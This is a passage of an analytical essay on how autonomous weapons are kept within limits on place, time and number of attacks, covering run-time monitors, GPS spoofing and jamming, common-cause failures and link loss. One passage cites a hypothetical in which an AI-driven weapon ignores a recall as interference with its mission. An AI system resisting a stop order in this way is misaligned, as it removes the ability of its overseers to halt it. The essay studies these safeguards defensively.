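The NASA device is separate from the autopilot and has its own sensors. Most commercial geofences share the autopilot's sensors and processor, so a fault in the autopilot can disable the fence too, as Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. They give the example of an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed American helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

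Even an independent device enforces whatever boundary someone has loaded into it. If a planner gets the first decimal place of a corner's latitude wrong, that corner moves by at least 11 kilometres.

### Where the weapon flies and where its warhead lands

Planners need to limit where a weapon's warheads may explode as well as where the weapon may fly, because a drone that carries missiles can stay inside its flight boundary and hit a house 3 kilometres beyond it. The limit on points of impact must include a margin for blast and fragments. If fragments are dangerous up to 200 metres away, the weapon should attack nothing within 200 metres of a village.

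The second fence is harder to enforce because the weapon has to compute the target's position as well as its own. A one-degree error in the measured direction of a target 3 kilometres away shifts the target's computed position by about 52 metres, in addition to any error in the weapon's estimate of its own position. The target may also move during the attack.

A munition's flight fence and attack fence can differ on purpose. If the munition has to cross a town to reach the front, its flight fence includes the town and its attack fence excludes it. This keeps the munition from choosing a target in the town, but it could still crash there if its engine fails.

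### Kill boxes and firing sectors

Armies set geographic limits on weapons long before they had geofences. Under the American doctrine for joint fire support, *JP 3-09*, units may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination, but in a restrictive fire area they need a headquarters' agreement to exceed certain restrictions. A kill box is an area in which aircraft and artillery may attack quickly because commanders have coordinated in advance. Fillman and DeFore (2022), in *Kill Box Update 2022*, trace the idea to a grid that planners created in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s.

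A kill box is mainly an agreement among friendly units about who may attack where. It doesn't physically stop a bomb, and a pilot who attacks inside it still has to identify the target. If an autonomous loitering munition uses a kill box as its geofence, identification depends entirely on the target profile.

Kill boxes also work only if every unit knows about them, which American forces failed to ensure for years. According to Fillman and DeFore, the software that distributed airspace orders was limited to a message format from 2004 that had no code for a kill box. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual gave instructions that units could not carry out on their digital systems, and the problem was discovered only in 2020. Fillman and DeFore want every kill box to appear in the airspace order. Otherwise, an autonomous munition could stay inside its box and attack a friendly patrol whose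 commander did not know about it.

For a gun, the equivalent limit is a firing sector, the range of directions in which it may fire. Software can enforce the sector, and so can a clamp on the mount or end-stops, which are solid parts that keep the gun from turning too far. If fitted, a steel end-stop seems about as reliable as a limit can be.

### The accident at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells. The official findings don't support treating the accident as an example of a robot weapon out of control, though it has since become a popular one.

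In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left, toward the rest of the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in less than a second.

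The guns had computerised firing boundaries, but these applied only in electric mode. That day the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrel and clamps it in place. The firing sector therefore depended on mechanical parts, and the board of inquiry found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, as Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. The board also found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and according to Lekota the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

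The inquiry and the police ruled out both a software fault and negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht (*Software acquitted*, 2008) that the end-stops seemed to have been missing. These would have blocked the swing and disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the army had completed its full report but still hadn't released it when a later minister answered questions about it (Politicsweb, *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*).

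Lohatla was a failure of a limit rather than an autonomous engagement, because the gun did not select a target. Manual mode, which people tend to think of as the cautious choice, switched off the software boundary and left the crews relying on worn metal parts. Past success was also misleading, since two days earlier another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns in the same exercise without an accident, although about a fifth of the army's guns turned out to have sheared pins.

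### Position errors and drift

A steel block can physically limit a gun's firing sector, but a drone's geofence depends on a computed position. In a case study in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a reconnaissance drone briefly crossed its geofence several times, possibly because of flawed position estimates. Satellite navigation is usually accurate to a few metres under open sky, but reflected signals or too few visible satellites can make it much less accurate.

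A drone that loses satellite signals can fall back on inertial navigation. Its accelerometers measure acceleration, and its computer adds this up over time to get speed, then adds up the speed to get position. A small constant error is therefore added up twice:

*position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²*

If the accelerometer is off by 0.0098 metres per second squared, one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position error after one minute is ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After ten minutes it is ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 kilometres. The error is a hundred times as large because it grows with the square of the flight time.

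Gyroscopes, which measure rotation, also add errors. If a gyroscope drifts by one degree an hour, the computer's estimate of which way is down gradually tilts, and it counts part of gravity as acceleration. This alone causes a position error of less than 2 metres after one minute but about 1.7 kilometres after ten.

Drift quickly shrinks the area that a geofenced munition can safely use. Suppose a munition patrols a square 5 kilometres on a side and needs 300 metres to turn around. If it knows its position almost exactly, it can use about 77% of the square. After ten minutes of drift at the accelerometer's rate, a safe margin would be about 2.1 kilometres on every side, which leaves 3% of the square. The designers can end the mission early, buy better sensors or accept that the munition may leave its area. An accelerometer ten times as accurate would contribute about 180 metres of error over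 the same period, but Young and colleagues note that most drones carry lower-grade inertial sensors to save weight and money.

### Matching the ground to a map

A weapon can correct drift in its estimated position by comparing the ground below with stored data. In terrain matching, a radar altimeter measures the weapon's height above the ground along the flight path. The computer subtracts this height from the weapon's altitude to get a profile of hills and valleys, then looks for the same profile in an elevation map. In image matching, the computer compares camera pictures with stored aerial or satellite images. Cruise missiles such as the American Tomahawk have used both methods for decades.

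In the earlier example, a match every minute would keep the drift to roughly 18 metres, plus the error of the match itself, if each match corrects speed as well as position. Correcting only position is less effective because after a minute the munition's computed speed is already wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, and this error would keep moving the estimate away from the true position.

Terrain matching works poorly over plains and not at all over open sea, where there are no hills to match. Image matching needs visible landmarks and reasonably recent pictures. Cloud, darkness, snow or smoke can hide the landmarks, and months of shelling can destroy them. A wrong match is worse than no match, because it replaces a gradual error with a sudden one that looks like a correction. Software can reject matches that are far from the inertial estimate. But after ten minutes of drift, a match 1.5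 kilometres from that estimate is plausible, so the check gets weaker as drift grows and correction becomes more important.

### Jamming and spoofing

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a much closer transmitter can easily drown them out. A jammed receiver usually loses its position fix, which the weapon's software can detect. Spoofing is more dangerous to a geofence because the receiver goes on reporting a position that looks normal. The software may then calculate that the weapon is inside its boundary when it is actually over a town.

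The first clear public demonstration of GPS spoofing on a drone took place in June 2012 at White Sands, New Mexico. At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, Todd Humphreys and his students took control of a hovering drone from about a kilometre away, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys explain that false signals made the drone's receiver report that it was rising, which forced the drone downward. The drone used civilian GPS, whose signals were not encrypted. A few months earlier, Iran had claimed to have captured an American military drone by spoofing, but the university's account treats that claim as unproven.

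Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that this protection is still largely unavailable to civilian operators, and that spoofing has interfered with US border-protection drones. Many cheap weapons in Ukraine use civilian parts, so they may have the same weakness. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that Russian jamming had reduced the success rate of American GPS-guided Excalibur shells to less than 10%.

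Drones from the war have also entered neighbouring countries, and it is often unclear why they crossed the border. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus's military said some had lost their way because of electronic warfare, but Polish officials thought Russia had sent them deliberately. By June 2026, warning apps in the Baltic states were going off almost daily (Tricarico, *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*, 2026). In August, NATO jets shot down a drone over eastern Latvia, and the Latvian authorities were considering whether Russian electronic warfare had diverted it (Enikos, *Συναγερμός στη Βαλτική*, 2026).

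More cases followed in November. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia, and people in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia were warned to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). On November 27 another drone briefly entered Latvia, and the military did not identify its origin (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

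These incidents show that armed drones often end up where nobody wants them, but not how often geofences fail, because nobody has published whether the drones had keep-out fences around NATO territory. Any such fences would have been useless if they used the same false position as the autopilot.

The best defence is a second source of position that an enemy can't corrupt with the same transmitter. NASA's prototype used a network of ground transmitters, which is practical on a test site but less so behind enemy lines. The 2026 survey suggests comparing satellite positions with inertial sensors or with movement measured by a camera. The comparison should catch a sudden jump of several kilometres. A spoofer's slow shift is harder to catch because it looks much like ordinary inertial drift.

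Drones in a swarm can compare positions with one another, but this won't reveal a spoofer that shifts every drone's computed position by the same amount, because the distances between the drones still look right. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) found that an independent fixed reference for some of the drones can solve this. In a simulation with eight vehicles, the method reduced an error of about 10 metres to 0.39 metres, even for drones without a reference of their own. However, the method depends on references that the enemy hasn't corrupted, and a simulation leaves out much of what happens to cameras in a war.

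Engineers can also design for a bounded position error. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a paper on keeping small drones apart, assumes that interference can shift a drone's position estimate by at most 60 metres along each horizontal axis. This is reasonable for poor reception, but an enemy who can shift the estimate by 2 kilometres has no reason to stop at 60 metres. Any guarantee based on such a limit therefore needs evidence that the weapon will detect larger errors.

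### Clocks and counters

Limits on time and number are simpler than limits on place. A cheap quartz clock drifts by much less than a second in two hours and needs no outside signal. An enemy can change it only by getting into the weapon or its software. A physical limit, such as a battery that runs down or a single warhead, is even better.

Spoofing a satellite signal can falsify the time as well as the position, as the University of Texas at Austin points out, so a weapon that uses the signal to check the time might run past its deadline. It can avoid this problem by counting seconds from launch on its own clock.

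Governments have already agreed on how often one kind of time limit may fail. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must disable most of the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines laid still works after 120 days. No comparable figure exists for drones that search for targets.

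But even a perfectly accurate clock can't detect who is in the area. Suppose civilian vehicles enter it at random times, at an average of three an hour. At least one will almost certainly arrive during a two-hour window. A ten-minute window cuts the chance to about 39%, which is a real improvement but still unsafe if a bus might match the target profile.

The age of the commander's information matters as much as the length of the window. If the last reconnaissance picture is 40 minutes old at launch and the munition takes 20 minutes to arrive, the ten-minute window closes 70 minutes after anyone last looked. By then the chance that a vehicle has entered is about 97%. This estimate assumes that vehicles arrive at random, but real traffic is less random. People flee along the same road at the same time, or return to their village when the shelling stops, so a quiet hour yesterday may not predict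 a quiet hour today. A short window helps most if someone checks the area just before it opens.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from a mistake without making the mistake less likely. A munition with one warhead that selects the wrong vehicle still destroys it. The limit is most valuable against repeated errors, since a weapon with 20 missiles and a faulty target profile could make the same mistake 20 times. The US Department of Defense explicitly requires its weapons to stay within limits on time and area, but a cap on the number of attacks would fall under "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A more explicit requirement for such a cap seems worthwhile for weapons that carry many shots.

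The cap is harder to enforce across a group. If a commander launches 20 single-use munitions but wants no more than five attacks, the munitions have to share a count of attacks over their communication links. If jamming cuts those links, each munition may count fewer than five attacks and go ahead with its own, even after the group has reached the limit. The commander could avoid this by launching only five munitions, but they would find fewer targets. Launching all 20 with only five authorized in advance to attack, and the rest only to search, also keeps the total at five, but the search munitions aren't much use without working links.

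### The boundary as a refuge

An enemy who learns where a weapon may not go can move there. During the Korean War, American commanders officially barred their pilots from crossing the Yalu River into China, and communist MiG fighters operated from airfields just beyond it. A geofence can create a similar refuge. Rocket launchers might fire from inside the munition's permitted area and then drive a few hundred metres out of it. A keep-out fence around a village offers the same protection, so it gives soldiers a reason to hide among the civilians it is meant to protect.

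An enemy could find the boundary by watching where drones repeatedly turn back or by examining one that has crashed. It can also exploit time windows, since a radar crew that knows when the munitions run out of fuel can stay silent until then. Spoofing could make a munition compute that it has left its area and must not attack, creating a refuge the commander never intended.

Commanders can change the boundaries from one mission to the next, which makes them harder for the enemy to learn. But friendly troops have to know the current boundaries to keep out of the way, and the more people who receive them, the more likely the enemy is to get them too. Encryption and small distribution lists reduce this risk, though the history of kill boxes suggests that getting a new boundary to every unit is already difficult.

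Launchers outside the boundary have only a partial refuge because the boundary, like a narrow target class, restricts only the targets the weapon selects on its own. A commander can still send piloted aircraft or drones across it, though this takes longer and some launchers will escape. Enlarging the area would catch more of them, but near a village it would also put more civilians within the weapon's reach.

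## How limits are enforced together, and how they fail together

A geofence or time window restrains a weapon only if some part of the weapon intervenes when the weapon is about to break the limit. Engineers often give this job to a run-time monitor, a simple, separate component that watches the main system and can override it. They also combine safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. This works well if the safeguards fail for different reasons, but a single jammer can disable several at once.

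### How a monitor takes over

Many monitors follow a design called the Simplex architecture, which *Certified Control* (2021) describes as two control systems running in parallel. One performs better but may contain neural networks that are hard to verify, while the other is simple and built by conservative methods. The designer defines a safe region, the set of states in which the vehicle keeps to its operating limits and avoids outcomes such as collisions. A smaller recovery region inside it contains the states from which the simple controller can always regain control without the vehicle leaving the safe region. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the vehicle leaves the recovery region, because after that the vehicle may still be safe for a moment, but nobody can guarantee that it will stay safe.

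A weapon in its final dive must start its backup action well before impact. Suppose a munition dives at 100 metres per second, 60 degrees below the horizontal, and its backup action is to pull up. If it can curve upwards at three times the acceleration due to gravity, its path is an arc with a radius of 100² / (3 × 9.8), or about 340 metres, and it loses 170 metres of height before it levels out. The dive covers that height in about two seconds, so the munition must start to pull up about two seconds before it would hit the ground. A monitor that notices a bus one second before impact is too late, unless the munition has another backup action, such as disarming the warhead.

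The best-known monitor of this kind in military service prevents crashes rather than attacks. In 2014 the US Air Force began to fit F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control. It has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had passed out. Its designers made it act very late because pilots who routinely fly low would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

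The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out a similar arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. It calls for a monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch between them and the complex function. The standard covers how an aircraft flies and has no rules for choosing targets.

Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The other requires no advance proof that the backup is safe, because the computer checks each backup plan during operation and keeps the latest safe one in reserve. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design of this second kind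 is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. This result presumably depends on the system knowing where the aircraft are, which an enemy may be able to prevent.

### What a monitor can check

A geofence monitor only has to compare positions with a boundary, but a monitor for the target class would have to recognise targets. It would therefore need its own classifier, with many of the same weaknesses as the one it was meant to check. No general-purpose monitor avoids this problem. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

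*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks high-level commands, whereas most monitors check physical safety, such as whether a car is about to hit something. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor tests whether it could still avoid restricted regions, reach its checkpoints and stay within its remaining budget. A weapon's monitor could similarly check a command to attack by testing whether the point of impact is inside the permitted area, whether the time window is still open and whether the weapon has any authorised attacks left. These checks require only arithmetic, which cannot establish whether the vehicle at the point of impact is an ambulance.

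Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, faced this problem in one of the earliest proposals for a monitor on a weapon, an "ethical governor" that he described from 2007 onward. The governor sits between a robot's planning software and its weapon, and forbids lethal force by default. It permits an attack only if no rule from the law of war or the rules of engagement prohibits it and at least one rule requires it. It then searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within limits. In a simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

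Forbidding force by default is a good idea, and a weapon that applies its rules without fear or anger might sometimes behave better than a soldier. But the governor has to get facts such as "these are fighters" and "this is a cemetery" from elsewhere, and if the sensors get them wrong, it will apply the right rules to the wrong situation.

Some critics doubt that the weapon would obey an order to stop. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that an AI system may treat such an order as interference with its mission. In its hypothetical example, a unit with the objective to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall after the situation has calmed down. The danger is much greater if the learned software itself interprets the stop command. If the command instead goes to a separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism, the main software cannot override it.

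### Why three safeguards may be little better than one

Suppose a munition has three safeguards, and each fails in 1 of every 100 cases where the munition is about to attack the wrong thing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of those cases, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. The shared cause then strikes once in 1,000 of these dangerous moments, and

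*chance that all three fail ≈ 1/1,000 + (9/1,000)³ ≈ 1/1,000*

Together, the three safeguards fail a thousand times more often than it first appeared, and only ten times less often than a single safeguard. Adding a fourth that is vulnerable to the same cause helps very little, and making the three more reliable against their separate faults doesn't help much either. But if the designers can cut the share of each safeguard's failures that comes from the common cause from a tenth to a hundredth, all three fail together only about once in 10,000 times.

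A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several safeguards at once. Most industries treat such failures as bad luck or bad design, but a weapon also has an enemy looking for the shared cause. Suppose a munition has three safeguards: a target profile, a geofence that relies on satellite navigation, and a supervisor connected by radio. If each fails once in a hundred uses and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. Jamming can disable both the geofence and the radio link, leaving only the profile, so the failure rate rises to one in a hundred while the jammer is on. Jamming can also create the danger, because the munition may drift toward a village just as its supervisor loses sight of it.

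| Shared cause | What it can defeat | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Satellite position, the supervisor's link, a count of attacks shared among munitions | The clock, the fuel supply, the target profile |
| A deceived camera | The target profile, a monitor that uses the same camera, a supervisor who watches its video | A geofence based on satellite navigation, the clock |
| A mistake in the mission file | The geofence, the time window, the list of targets | The fuel supply, the number of warheads |
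| Out-of-date reconnaissance | The commander's choice of target class, place and time | A supervisor with fresh pictures |
| A failed processor | Every safeguard that runs on it, perhaps including the stop command | A separate device with its own power |

If a decoy or a printed patch fools the main classifier, a second classifier that monitors it using the same camera image may well make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. For example, if a classifier mistakes a bus for a launcher, identical copies given the same image will too. Different algorithms or different kinds of sensor share fewer failures, so a radar that measures an object's size and speed is a better check on a camera than another camera is.

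People and machines can also fail for the same reason. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado relied on the computer it was supposed to check, so the two together gave little more protection than the computer alone.

### When a weapon cannot confirm a limit

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A car can usually pull over, but a munition in flight carries explosives and has to come down somewhere. The US Department of Defense requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits to end it or get operator input, but designers still have to decide what the weapon does next. Every option has drawbacks, and an enemy can exploit each one.

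| Action | Main cost | What an enemy might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack | The target escapes, and the live weapon is still in the air | Protection, if the enemy can trigger the abort |
| Return | The weapon needs fuel and a reliable position, and carries explosives back toward friendly troops | A trail to the launch site |
| Loiter | The weapon burns fuel, and without outside corrections its position error grows | Time to move the target or shoot the weapon down |
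| Self-destruct | The army loses the weapon, and fragments fall on whoever is below | A cheap way to destroy it |
| Ask an operator | Somebody has to be reachable and have time to answer | A delay, or no answer at all if the link is down |
| Continue | The weapon may break the limit | A weapon without a supervisor, which may be easier to deceive |

Jamming prevents a weapon from asking an operator for instructions, and may also prevent it from returning unless it has another way to navigate. The same cause can therefore defeat both the safeguards and the safest responses to their failure. Designers can have a munition first ask for instructions, then loiter for a few minutes, and finally fly to an empty field that planners chose before launch and destroy itself there. But if the munition is lost, it may destroy itself over the wrong field.

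The choice can also depend on facts the weapon is bad at recognising. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for rules that switch a weapon between attacking, aborting and disabling itself, says that a weapon should disarm if non-combatants capture it but self-destruct if hostile forces do. The rule is meant to spare non-combatants who find a crashed drone, for example, but the drone would have to tell them from soldiers, probably with damaged sensors. If it mistook them for soldiers, it would self-destruct and kill them.

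An enemy who can trigger aborts can use them as a defence. If 100 munitions would normally destroy 80 targets, and jamming makes 70 of the munitions abort, the remaining 30 destroy about 24 targets. The attacker then has to launch more than three times as many munitions for the same result. The defender needs only some jammers for this protection and doesn't have to shoot anything down.

More safeguards also mean more needless aborts. If each of three safeguards can stop an attack, and each wrongly stops 2% of proper attacks, together they stop about 6%. That may be acceptable near a town, but when a ship is under missile attack, a needless abort can lead to deaths on board. The best fallback depends on the mission, and a commander needs to know before launch which one is set.

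### Boats that stopped by themselves

The US Navy's tests of uncrewed boats in 2025 show that even stopping a boat can go wrong. Boats ought to be the easiest to stop, because they can switch off their engines and float.

In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled, and became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them ashore. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

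Two months later, a software glitch stalled a drone boat off the California coast, and another autonomous boat ran into it moments afterward, according to a Reuters report cited in DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025). A boat that stops suddenly near others is safe only if they notice and steer around it.

In the third case, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed vessels adrift off California for almost an hour in August 2025. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) also reports that Starlink had struggled in April to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thinks the risk of outages is worth accepting because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere.

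The May boats seem to have fallen back on a built-in response, the July boat broke down, and in August the operators lost contact. In May and August, a single problem each time stopped many boats at once. If each of 30 boats had an independent 1% chance of stopping, all 30 would almost never stop together. Commanders who rely on large numbers of boats to win should therefore worry more about causes of failure that the boats share than about how often one boat fails.

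Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* reports that Anduril defends its setbacks as trial and error. This is a reasonable defence of failures in tests, which exist to find such problems. Uncrewed boats have also proved useful since then. In June 2026, one made by Saronic, a Texas company, picked up the crew of a downed helicopter (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The rescue is encouraging, but it is poor evidence of how a fleet of these boats would behave under jamming.

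### Whether to continue after link loss

The hardest choice is what an armed drone should do when it loses contact with its operator. Supporters of letting it continue argue that this is a military necessity, because links tend to fail where the fighting is heaviest and a drone that always aborts its mission there is of little use.

On the night of October 14, 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's accounts with Starshield, the military version of Starlink, at the request of the White House, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Drones lost their connections when they flew above a certain speed. That speed changed from day to day, and Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that it once fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour. A Ukrainian corps told NV, in *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026), that it had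 cancelled some missions. One commander's troops lost drones worth more than $1 million, and the disruption halted attacks for three days, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, which cites the New York Times. Another unit told Militarnyi that the situation was difficult but under control.

The speed limit began as a safeguard. An official at a charity that supplies the army told Militarnyi that terminals lose their connection above roughly 70 kilometres per hour under restrictions that followed the blocking of Russian users. Special accounts exempted Ukrainian forces. When the exemption stopped working properly, drones across the combat zone had trouble at about the same time. The official did not rule out a software fault. Jewett (2026) writes in *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy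 reported further restrictions to European leaders in November.

An army with this experience has a strong reason to want drones that can finish a mission alone, and its opponent may not refrain from using them. *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Russia is developing such drones.

Opponents reply that losing the link removes the only human check left after launch, which is also the only safeguard that can react to something nobody foresaw. If drones carry on without a supervisor, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link. Jamming often disrupts satellite navigation too, so a drone may start making its own decisions just as its position data becomes less reliable.

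Each argument is right about some missions, depending mostly on whether the commander was counting on the supervisor when approving them. A commander who sends a radar-hunting munition over an empty stretch of sea might reasonably have approved it without a supervisor, so losing the link to the supervisor changes little. But if the supervisor was the reason the commander thought it acceptable to search a road that civilians use, losing the link removes that reason, however valuable the targets are.

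A weapon that continues after losing its link might finish an attack on a marked target, which adds little risk if the tracker holds, or search for a new target, which is a much larger step. It could therefore be given a narrower range of decisions after link loss, for example by attacking only targets that an operator has already approved. Jamming would still offer some protection, but less than if every drone went home. This limit also avoids the perverse result of giving a weapon more freedom when people know less about what it is doing.

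Another approach is to make the weapon's authority temporary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying AI systems, including autonomous weapons, to identified legal persons through cryptographically secured legal instruments, which software evaluates while the system is running. It also proposes that people be able to revoke a system's authority, but jamming may prevent a revocation order from reaching the weapon. A lease solves this problem by allowing the weapon to attack only while it holds a recent permission, so it must stop attacking if that permission expires without being renewed.

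The length of the lease is a compromise between tolerating lost signals and stopping the weapon quickly. If headquarters renews the permission every 10 seconds and each renewal lasts two minutes, the weapon can miss several renewals and keep operating. But if the link fails just after a renewal, the weapon can go on attacking for almost two minutes after its supervisor wants it to stop, and at 30 metres per second it covers about 3.6 kilometres in that time. A shorter lease reduces this danger but makes it easier for the enemy to stop the weapon by jamming the link. A munition that hunts radars for two hours beyond radio range would need a two-hour lease, which would be no different from an ordinary time window.

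## How limits change after a weapon enters service

A geofence or a time window restrains a weapon only until somebody changes the software, which is easy to do. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armed forces built their procedures around hardware, setting rules for a piece of equipment, then buying it and maintaining it for years. Those procedures hardly allow for an update a week later that greatly expands what the equipment can do.

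A weapon that officials approved with a narrow decision scope can end up with a wider one in four ways:

- Engineers update its software or retrain its classifier.
- Somebody switches on a mode that the manufacturer built in and the army had left off.
- A commander uses the weapon in a setting that the approval did not cover.
- The weapon stays the same, but the control software that assigns its targets takes over more of the choice.

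### What counts as a substantial change

The American directive requires a new senior review for a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, its intended missions, environments or targets, or the expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that the earlier approval does not cover it. An ordinary weapon converted into an autonomous one also needs this review, unless its intended use is exempt.

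The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially" and assigns no one to judge whether an update qualifies. Suppose officials approve a munition whose classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. The developers retrain it every month to keep up with new camouflage, and each update also raises that rate by 15%. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the rate is 1.15¹² ≈ 5.4 times as high, so the munition wrongly flags more than 5 in 1,000.

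The wording handles this better than one might expect, because it makes the version that officials approved the baseline, not last month's. Measured against that baseline, the munition has changed a great deal. But somebody has to keep the approved version, test every later version against it, and report any unwelcome result to officials who could take the weapon away.

The word "intended" causes more trouble, because the munition in the example is still meant to attack the same targets in the same places. A review would therefore depend on a substantial change in its "algorithms" or in the expected countermeasures. The enemy's new camouflage might count as a substantial change in countermeasures, unless the approval already allowed for changing camouflage. Retraining alters the numbers inside the classifier but leaves most of the code alone, so an engineer and a lawyer could honestly disagree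 about whether the algorithm has changed.

How much a service can update a weapon without new approval also depends heavily on how broadly officials wrote the first approval. One that covers "military vehicles" allows many more updates than one that covers a single model of rocket launcher, so a service that expects frequent updates has a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start. Officials could mostly solve this problem by setting numerical limits in the approval, such as a maximum rate of false alarms on a fixed set of test images, and requiring the service to seek approval again if a new version exceeds them.

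An unmodified munition may behave quite differently from what officials had in mind if the enemy changes its tactics, for example by jamming heavily, but the re-approval rule applies only to new versions. The US Department of Defense covers this case with a weaker duty, which is to monitor for changes in the environment that call for more testing.

Updates will probably become more frequent. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review every weapon every month, so in practice the rule's effect depends mostly on which updates the services choose to send them.

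### Modes that are already on board

Some weapons can do more than their users allow, so the limit on them is partly an order to the operator. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the US company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but people flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Anduril's Altius drones are a stronger example because they could carry out the whole mission without their operators, who reportedly approve each target.

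The directive requires senior review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but it counts only the autonomous modes that the Pentagon intends to use. A drone might therefore skip the review if its software could select targets but the Pentagon had recorded it as semi-autonomous only. Commanders would need approval to use the drone autonomously later, but a unit under fire could break that rule by changing its settings. If the drone lacked the software, the unit would have to install it first. Officials could narrow the gap by having manufacturers remove unused modes, or lock them with a key that a higher headquarters holds. Locking a mode would keep it available for emergencies, which are presumably why an army would pay for it.

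Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has described a switch of this kind, though Kyiv has not confirmed it. He said that in about mid-2024 a swarm of 10 drones near the town of Chasiv Yar went into "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without further human input. The claim became public only in June 2026, and developers have an obvious interest in making drones seem capable. Small Wars Journal also writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance systems that Ukrainian firms openly sell.

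### Use outside the approved setting

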